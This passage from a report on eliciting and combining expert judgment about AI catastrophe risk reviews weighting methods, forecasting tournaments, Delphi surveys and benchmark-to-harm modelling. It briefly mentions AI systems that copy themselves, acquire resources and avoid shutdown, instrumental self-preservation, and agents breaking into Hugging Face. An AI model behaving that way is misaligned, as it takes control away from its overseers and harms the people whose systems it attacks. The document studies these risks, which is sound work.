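Performance weights, which are based on experts' answers to seed questions, nearly always score well on those same questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared them with equal weights in 33 studies, and the performance weights scored better in all but one. A fairer test is to calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and score the pooled distribution on the rest. With ten seed questions, for example, Colson and Cooke used eight to set the weights and two to test them, and repeated this for all 45 possible choices. In this test, performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

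Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights did better in 42 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that happening in so many studies would be less than 1 in 5 million.

The size and type of the gain matter more for a safety decision than the number of wins. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights; a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Performance weights won because their narrower ranges outweighed their slightly worse calibration. Narrower ranges help someone planning a budget, but they are less useful to a company that compares the top of a range with a risk limit. The company may even be worse off if the truth exceeds the top of the range more often.

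Performance weights also made the best guesses more accurate. Over 570 questions, they reduced the typical error by about 39 percent compared with averaging the experts' medians. (Cooke and colleagues call this a 65 percent reduction, but 65 percent is how much larger the error was when medians were averaged.) Averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights reduced the error by about 32 percent. An analyst who can't find suitable seeds can therefore still reduce error a lot by averaging distributions instead of best guesses.

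Some researchers found smaller gains or none. Robert Clemen, who first asked whether the advantage would hold on new questions, removed one seed question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights did better in 9 of them, which could easily be chance. In 2009, Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng tested 40 studies and found no significant difference.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. In their coin example, one expert gives heads an 80 percent chance and the other gives it 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weights, and the pooled chance of tails is 50 percent. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, which lowers the pooled chance of tails to 32 percent when the outcome to be predicted is a tail. Removing one head likewise lowers the pooled chance of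 heads to 32 percent. This bias is a good reason to discount the early tests, but the example does not show how large it was in real panels.

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both large comparisons, and people who use the method produced nearly all the data. However, the data are public, and Justin Eggstaff and colleagues reached a similar result with 62 mostly older studies, in which performance weights won 45 times. The same score is used to set the weights and to pick the winner, so someone who cares only about calibration would judge the results differently.

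There is stronger evidence that some experts are better than others. About three quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times to see how much the experts would differ through luck alone. If luck explained all the differences, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95 percent of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels, where equal weights would do just as well.

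### Ice sheets and sea level

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) shows how much can depend on a few experts. At workshops in Washington and near London in 2018, the researchers asked 22 specialists how far melting ice in Greenland and Antarctica would raise the sea. The specialists discussed the questions together but answered them privately, along with 16 seed questions. The researchers left out two who had misunderstood part of the task.

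The remaining 20 experts had calibration scores from 0.52 down to about 1 in 70 million. Only eight scored above the 0.01 cut-off, and two of those eight together received 58 percent of the weight. A higher cut-off would have given the best pooled score but left only these two, both from the Washington workshop. Bamber and colleagues chose the lower one so that both workshops would be represented.

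If the world warms by 5°C by 2100, the pooled median for sea-level rise from ice sheets is 51 centimetres, with a 5 percent chance of more than 178. At 2°C, the figures are 26 and 81 centimetres. After adding other causes, such as seawater expanding as it warms, the researchers found that a total rise of more than 2 metres was within the 90 percent range for 5°C. They recommended that coastal planners consider rises of that size.

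The exact weights of the eight experts made little difference to this warning. Bamber and colleagues report in their supplement that weighting the same eight equally would have raised the 95th percentile for 2100 at 5°C from 170 to 179 centimetres (both figures leave out the rate at which the ice was already melting). Removing any one expert also had little effect on the pooled scores. Excluding the other twelve experts mattered more. An equal average of the whole panel had a calibration score of 0.13 on the seed questions, against 0.63 for the weighted eight, though this comparison favours the weighted eight because the same questions were used to set their weights.

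The weights would have been much less stable with the best-scoring cut-off. Cooke and colleagues recalculated them for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues concluded that their tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights. In an earlier ice-sheet study with ten experts, equal weights had done slightly better on held-out questions.

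Hanea and Nane argue that experts with zero weight still contribute, because their answers help set the range of possible values. In the earlier ice-sheet study, removing one such expert lowered the pooled result's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. This shows that the expert mattered, but it also suggests that the result was fragile.

The researchers also had to combine the estimates for the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets. For 2300 at 5°C, the three 95th percentiles add up to about 12 metres, which would be the 95th percentile of the total only if all three ice sheets reached their extremes together. If they melted independently, it would be about 8.2 metres. The experts thought rapid melting in one made it more likely in the others, which gave 9.7 metres. A company that assumes its safeguards fail independently could underestimate an extreme outcome in the same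 way.

### When not to pool

Performance weights cannot fix an average when the experts split into two camps with different models of the world, as they did over the reactor shell at Peach Bottom. Suppose half of a panel thinks criminals could easily steal a powerful AI model and puts the chance of a resulting disaster at 10 percent a year. The other half thinks theft is almost impossible and puts the chance at 0.01 percent. The average is about 5 percent, which nobody on the panel believes.

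That average is correct for the first year if each camp is equally likely to be right, but misleading after that. A steady risk of 5 percent a year means a 40 percent chance of disaster within ten years, but the camps' own ten-year figures, 65 and 0.1 percent, average 33 percent. If ten years pass safely, the pessimists' view becomes less likely, so the pooled risk for the next year falls to about 2.6 percent. The average also hides the fact that the best use of the company's money depends on which camp is right. If theft is easy, the company should spend heavily on security, and if it isn't, the money would do more good elsewhere.

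When experts' ranges do not overlap, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke advise going back to the experts, because they may have understood the question differently. If they all understood it the same way, the analyst can ask each expert for two probabilities, one assuming that theft is easy and one that it is hard. If the experts agree on both, they disagree only about how hard theft is, and the company can test that by hiring people to attempt one.

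If a decision is needed before the results are in, the analyst can report both camps' estimates and calculate how probable it must be that the pessimists are right for the risk to exceed the threshold. With estimates of 10 and 0.01 percent and a threshold of 2 percent, that probability is about 20 percent. A regulator who gives the pessimists at least a 25 percent chance of being right should therefore reject the system, and does not need to settle on an exact weight for each camp.

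## Whether exchanging arguments reduces disagreement about AI risk

When a panel splits into two camps, the analyst can have the camps exchange arguments before deciding whether to pool their estimates. In the most intensive attempt to do this for the risk of an AI catastrophe, participants spent up to 100 hours on the project and learned to state each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly changed.

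### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted participants to persuade each other as well as forecast, so it offered prizes for good written arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants refined their forecasts and reasons in teams.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it scored forecasts about years after 2030 with reciprocal scoring, in which people also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and the closest predictions score best. This rewards people for understanding the other side, but it does not reveal mistakes that everyone makes.

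The table shows the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
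| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about 8 times the superforecasters', and for extinction by 2030 it was 200 times. Estimates varied even more within each group. In the tournament's data, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. Most AI experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Some of the spread among the smallest estimates probably comes from people's difficulty expressing small probabilities rather than from their views on AI.

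Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months of discussion neither side materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when no feedback is coming that could embarrass them. The most worried participants made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others would be. The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses humans would make the same forecasts for good reasons. The misjudgement of other people's views is stronger evidence of bias, and may mean that worried experts talk mostly to each other.

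Experts can keep disagreeing after exchanging arguments even if none of them is biased. Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge among them. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting points is doubtful. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1 percent and a worried expert at 20 percent, and both see a test result that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The sceptic should move to 0.4 percent and the expert to 50 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 50.

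People with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well someone predicts others' forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent overall and 0.24 percent in the top 20 percent by reciprocal score. The lower figure comes from only five people, so it may be unreliable. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group. They were no better than experts at predicting experts' forecasts.

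The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned participants came largely through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant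 31, including video calls in which a member of each camp summarized the other's views.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million or its annual economic output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
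|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, every sceptic still gave a lower estimate than every concerned participant. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave as a reason how politicians and the public had reacted to AI after GPT-4's release. There was no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so the debate may have had even less effect than the small change suggests.

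Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the camps simply misunderstood each other, because each could summarize the other's main arguments. But the sceptics' summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* leaves out at least one argument, a concerned participant's point that survival also requires many things to go right. The omission matters because sceptics often argued that extinction was unlikely, since so many things would have to go wrong.

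### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most had to have an answer by 2030. The camps and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and everyone made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising. If *U* is an existential catastrophe and *C* is a "yes" to the crux, a consistent forecaster's estimates satisfy

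P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C).

Rosenberg and colleagues asked for every term except the last, which they calculated from the others. In one of their illustrations, a concerned person whose estimate is 25 percent sees a 20 percent chance of good news that would lower that estimate to 6.2 percent. Without the good news, the estimate must rise to 29.7 percent to keep the weighted average at 25 percent.

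One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said such a demonstration would worry them more than theoretical arguments had, while the concerned camp would be reassured if years passed without one. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

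The camps disagreed mainly about what would follow from events in the 2020s, and much less about which events to expect. Nobody found a single question whose answer in 2030 would end the disagreement. Such a question would exist if, for example, two people agreed that the risk is 20 percent if AI gains some ability by 2030 and zero otherwise, but one gave the ability a 90 percent chance and the other 1 percent. Their estimates today would be 18 and 0.2 percent, and they would agree once they learned in 2030 whether AI had gained it. However, the researchers did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, which might close more of the gap.

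The two camps also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Neither camp expected economic effects or progress in many AI abilities to be very informative. Both would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds, which suggests that people partly rely on the judgement of those they trust.

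The concerned and sceptical camps were closer in their longer-term forecasts. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned camp and 2450 for the sceptics. Their median probabilities for a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or widespread misery, were 40 percent and 30 percent respectively. This agreement is of little use to a regulator deciding about a model this year.

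The sceptics also took the risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". People whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 may therefore still agree that a risk is higher than society should accept, if even the lower estimate is above their limit.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields also tend to produce modest changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one said their beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some of those scholars could run new studies together, but people who disagree about extinction in 2100 have no experiment to run.

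### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method with 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025 the experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each answering only for the kinds they knew about. In October and November they saw anonymous reasons and histograms of everyone's answers, and could revise their ratings. About four fifths completed all three rounds.

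For each of 24 risks, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to rights or democracy. Assuming governments and companies took no extra precautions, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10 percent for 18 of the risks. The average was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5 percent) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21 percent). With practical, cost-effective precautions, both averages fell to about 12 percent, but the average for every risk stayed above 5 percent.

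These figures cannot be added to give a total risk. If the 24 catastrophes were independent, with 18 at 10 percent and six at 5 percent, the chance of at least one in five years would be 89 percent. If they always happened together, it could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Their categories also overlap. For example, if a developer released a model early to beat a rival and terrorists used it in an attack, the attack could count as a weapons risk, a dangerous capability and a result of competition. To get a usable total, an analyst could ask each expert for the probability of at least one catastrophe from any of the 24 causes.

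The individual figures may also be too high. Someone with no firm view might divide the points equally among the five levels, which gives catastrophe 20 percent. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a probability above 5 percent that, even with precautions, AI systems that work less well for some groups of people than for others will cause a catastrophe within five years. Unequal performance is a real harm, but such a high figure suggests that experts were reluctant to give very low numbers or were thinking of harms other than deaths. A few high answers may also have pulled up the averages, as they did in the AI Impacts survey.

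The financial limit may explain a large part of the results. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot tests because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage every year. An expert who added up losses over five years would reach the new limit with losses of only $20 billion a year. Saeri and colleagues argue that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That is true of a million deaths, but it's less clear for $100 billion of fraud spread across the world.

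Other panels' estimates look much lower. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35 percent, but they were asked about catastrophes that killed about 800 million people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, is a closer comparison. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and at most a 25 percent chance that one would happen by 2031. The Delphi experts gave nearly that same 25 percent probability to a single one of their 24 risks, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The two panels can both be right only if most of the Delphi catastrophes would coincide, or would be gradual or intangible harms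 that the Longitudinal panel did not count as events.

The disagreement that remained in the Delphi study was mainly about the extremes of severity. Most experts expected substantial harm but differed sharply on how many points to give to catastrophe, especially for dangerous capabilities, concentration of power and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. They agreed much more about who was most exposed to AI risks (users and the public) and who was most responsible for reducing them (developers and governments). Saeri and colleagues consider disputes about exposure largely factual. Disputes about responsibility are largely about values, such as whether a company that rents out computers should be responsible for what its customers do with them.

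Adversarial collaboration has been suggested as a possible way to settle disagreements that Delphi could not. The 2023 attempt gives little reason to expect this for catastrophic risks, though the method might work better for narrower questions that researchers can test within a year.

### Asking what happens if AI progress is slow or rapid

An analyst can separate some causes of disagreement without changing anybody's mind. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a scenario in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a scenario in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

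| Median expert estimate of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose two experts consider only two scenarios and both accept the figures for 2100, a risk of 2 percent without rapid AI progress and 10 percent with it. One gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance, so their overall risk estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 2.8 percent. The other gives it a 60 percent chance and arrives at 6.8 percent. They disagree only about the speed of AI progress, and by 2030 they will know who was closer. Now suppose two other experts both give rapid progress a 50 percent chance, but one puts the risk at 1 percent without it and 2 percent with it, while the other puts these risks at 10 and 30 percent. Their overall estimates are 1.5 and 20 percent, and learning how fast AI progresses will not resolve their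 disagreement. Someone who asked all four experts only for the overall risk could not tell what each pair disagreed about.

The panel also produced a figure of 23 percent for rapid progress, but an analyst should not use it as a weight in this calculation. The figure is the share of panel members whom the average expert expects to say, in 2030, that rapid progress was the closest match to what happened. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of the figure in *Introducing LEAP* (2025) after a reader complained.

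Conditional estimates are also easy to compare wrongly. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked superforecasters to assume that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply. Hadshar reports that their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent. But the lower figure was for extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not specify a cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1 percent in the main tournament, so the assumption may have changed their views very little.

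Even if discussion led every expert to adopt the same forecast, each expert's own uncertainty would remain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divided the variation in the panel's forecasts into differences between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Across all the questions, each of these accounted for about half of the variation.

### Which procedure suits which disagreement

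| Cause of disagreement | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Estimates change a lot with the death toll, period or cause | Agree on the wording first, and ask about several levels of harm |
| Forecasts of AI progress | Estimates converge when everyone assumes the same scenario | Ask conditional questions, and score short-range forecasts |
| Knowledge of the arguments | Estimates change after people read or explain the other side's case | Provide briefings, exchange reasons or hold debates |
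| General outlook | People understand each other and still disagree | Look for cruxes, and report the camps separately |
| Selection of respondents | The median depends on whom the organizer invites | Sample from a defined population, and publish response rates |

Defining the outcome more precisely did not clearly reduce disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity, rather than how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe, the median answer was 1 percent among sceptics and 32 percent in the concerned camp. The ratio between the medians fell from about 170 to 32, but the gap grew from 20 to 31 percentage points.

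Some evidence suggests that experts' knowledge of safety research may affect their views on AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and others as a potential agent that might resist control. About 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting its premises.

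That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The correlation was only −0.23, which means that familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field ran an experiment to test whether reading changes opinions, randomly giving participants one of three warnings about AI or other technologies, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a modest effect. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had far more exposure to the arguments than a short text can give, and still barely changed their views. Briefings are worthwhile for people new to the subject, but they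 are unlikely to change the minds of those who have already studied it.

Differences in general outlook are the hardest cause of disagreement to address. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. Both outlooks have historical support, but the two camps disagree about which history is relevant.

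An analyst can find out how much evidence lies behind an estimate. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a harm and how strong it is against. Someone who says 5 percent only because it sounds suitably low could easily change their estimate when given more information, so the answers would show an organizer where a briefing is most likely to help.

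Discussion cannot correct for selection, because people who don't join the panel take no part in it. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100. The experts on the 2026 panel, using the same death toll to define catastrophe, gave 10 percent even when they assumed rapid progress. The estimates could differ without anyone having changed their mind, since the two groups contained different people. In the Delphi study, experts could nominate themselves, and only a fifth of the 826 people whose invitations the organizers could track completed the survey. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10 percent. Organizers could ask people who decline one short question about the size of the risk and check whether their answers differ from the panel's.

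## Turning AI test results into estimates of harm

A developer can report exactly how many tasks an AI model solved in a test, but a risk threshold concerns deaths or money, so nobody can compare the two directly. If a model solves 55 percent of a set of security puzzles, someone still has to judge which criminals would use it, what stops them today, and whether the model would help them get past it. Researchers have measured very little of this, so experts must supply most of the numbers.

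### From a benchmark score to a dollar figure

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, designed a six-step method to support claims such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90 percent confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

The analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, victim and attack. Standard lists give 560 combinations for cyberattacks, so the analysts keep mainly those that are plausible, common in past records and likely to become easier with AI. This favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as attacks by an AI agent acting on its own. Writing in December 2025, Murray and colleagues expected new kinds of attack to be a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. About seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. None of the scenarios resembled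 this break-in, though one case does not show that Murray and colleagues misjudged the total.

Next, the analysts express each scenario's expected annual harm as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success, and the damage per success. Anterola and colleagues' formula also includes the last two, but has a single figure for attempts in place of the first two. Separating attackers from attempts shows whether AI brings in new criminals or leads existing ones to make more attempts. The analysts also divide the probability of success into the stages an attacker must get through, stopping once an expert could reasonably judge each stage.

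They then use incident records, industry figures and past cases to estimate what each factor would be without AI, and ask a specialist to check the results. This baseline doesn't work for attacks that nobody attempts without AI, because zero attackers multiplied by any amount is still zero.

In the fourth step, the analysts choose a measurable indicator for each factor. Trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI are more informative than most tests, but they are expensive and soon go out of date. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that researchers can run cheaply on any model. A benchmark has to be relevant to the factor and accepted by other researchers, and the best models must still score well below the maximum. Its tasks must also be ranked by difficulty, so that the hardest task a model can solve summarizes its ability.

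Experts use the IDEA protocol to estimate how the factor depends on the indicator. For each of about five tasks, they imagine a model that solves the task more than nine times out of ten and usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate the factor, assuming that attackers have full use of the model. Connecting these estimates gives a curve that an analyst can use to estimate the factor for other models. Because the experts assume full use, the curve doesn't account for safeguards. A company with good filters would have to multiply the estimate by the probability that attackers get past them.

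Finally, a computer combines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws one value at random from the range for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If 1,200 of 10,000 results are above $100 million, there is a 12 percent chance that expected annual harm is above that amount, provided the inputs are sound.

That is different from a 12 percent chance of losing $100 million next year. A threat that costs $1 billion every year has the same expected annual harm as one that costs $100 billion once a century, but only the second could exceed a limit on losses from a single catastrophe. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when a few extreme losses make up much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

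### How cybersecurity experts interpreted one benchmark

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, had already tried linking benchmark scores to risk for a single stage of an attack. The question was how likely a criminal group targeting a large company was to develop and deploy malware successfully. Professional forecasters had put this probability at 25 percent without AI.

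The experts considered five of the 40 security puzzles in the Cybench benchmark. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. For each of the five, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the puzzle and make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise.

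Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, and nine took part. The researchers removed the answers of two who had misunderstood the question, and two others left after an hour, so the results cover seven experts for the two easiest tasks and five for the rest. The experts worked in two groups that did not hear each other's discussions. The averages in the table come from the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published.

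| Fastest human time | Average before discussion | Average after | Range after | Group A after | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 35% | 28% | 25.5–30% | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 36% | 36% | 27–45% | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 36% | 35% | 30–45% | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 44% | 48% | 33–60% | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 57% | 58% | 38–75% | 72% | 38% |

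Discussion changed the averages little, except on the easiest task, where one expert went from 75 to 30 percent. It brought some members of the same group closer together. On the four-hour task, group A's answers ranged from 40 to 60 percent before discussion and from 55 to 60 percent after. But the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. On the hardest task, the members of each group nearly agreed with each other, at 38 percent in one group and just over 70 in the other, so a study with only one group would have missed the disagreement.

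Both groups had plausible reasons. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, unlike a tidy, isolated puzzle, and that few people know how to get the most out of a model. On the hardest task, group A's estimate implies an uplift of 47 percentage points and group B's implies 13, even though both are based on the same test result.

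The exact figures deserve little weight. Answers such as 25.1 and 25.5 percent suggest that some experts started from the baseline they had been given and added a little. The tasks came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt this pushed them to raise their estimate each time. Some also asked how strong the victim's defences were and how long the criminals had, neither of which the question specified. The disagreement between the groups is more informative. Murray and colleagues concluded that writing more puzzles of this type would not resolve it, and that researchers should use tasks closer to real attacks or measure how much AI helps people.

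### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In December 2025, SaferAI published results for nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It used Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws, for every factor that needed an indicator. Neither benchmark tests skill at deceiving people, which some of the attacks depend on.

A human panel estimated the effect of AI in only one of nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a complete response required 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, followed by a second round. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model to simulate five experts, a method SaferAI considers experimental.

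The language model also answered the ransomware questions, so its estimates can be compared with the panel's. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the panel's on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. After the simulation multiplied the factors together, the panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

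Expected losses were higher with the AI of late 2025 in most of the nine scenarios, and invoice fraud had the largest relative increase. For a hypothetical AI that could fully solve both benchmarks, estimated losses were generally higher still. In two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage, current AI appeared to reduce losses. The rationale in the language model's output was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

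SaferAI also found a statistical reason for these reductions. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline gives a 90 percent chance that an attack costs $100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it costs $5 million, for an average of $590,000. An estimator who believes that AI makes attacks worse might raise the usual cost to $150,000 but overlook the expensive cases, which would cut the average by about three quarters.

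The human panel's results were widely spread and lopsided, with a few very high values pulling the average increase in risk above the middle half of the simulated results. Uncertainty also grew with the ability of the AI. Experts disagreed most about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the tasks became harder. Disagreement about probabilities did not grow, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent.

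An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a good reason to give a wide range. SaferAI measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some outliers were about as confident as the people they disagreed with.

The choice of benchmark also affected the human experts' estimates, which rose more steeply with progress on BountyBench than on Cybench. This may be because BountyBench is more realistic or because its five selected tasks covered a wider range of difficulty. SaferAI describes all the results as illustrative and advises against basing decisions on them without further validation.

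### Epidemic risk and a capability that came early

An analyst can also skip the separate stages and ask how a test result would change the risk of the final harm. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions about AI.

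| Assumption | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards and the screening together removed about 90% of the added risk. An AI company could not attribute all of that reduction to its own filters, because part of it depends on a law that applies to other companies.

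Most participants expected that only after 2030 would AI match virologists on a test of how to fix problems in laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, and that o3 scored 43.8 percent.

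Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that this news should raise the estimate for 2028 about fivefold, to 1.5 percent. A later survey shows little sign of such a rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3 percent, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is only suggestive, because the panel was different and some members may not have known about o3's result.

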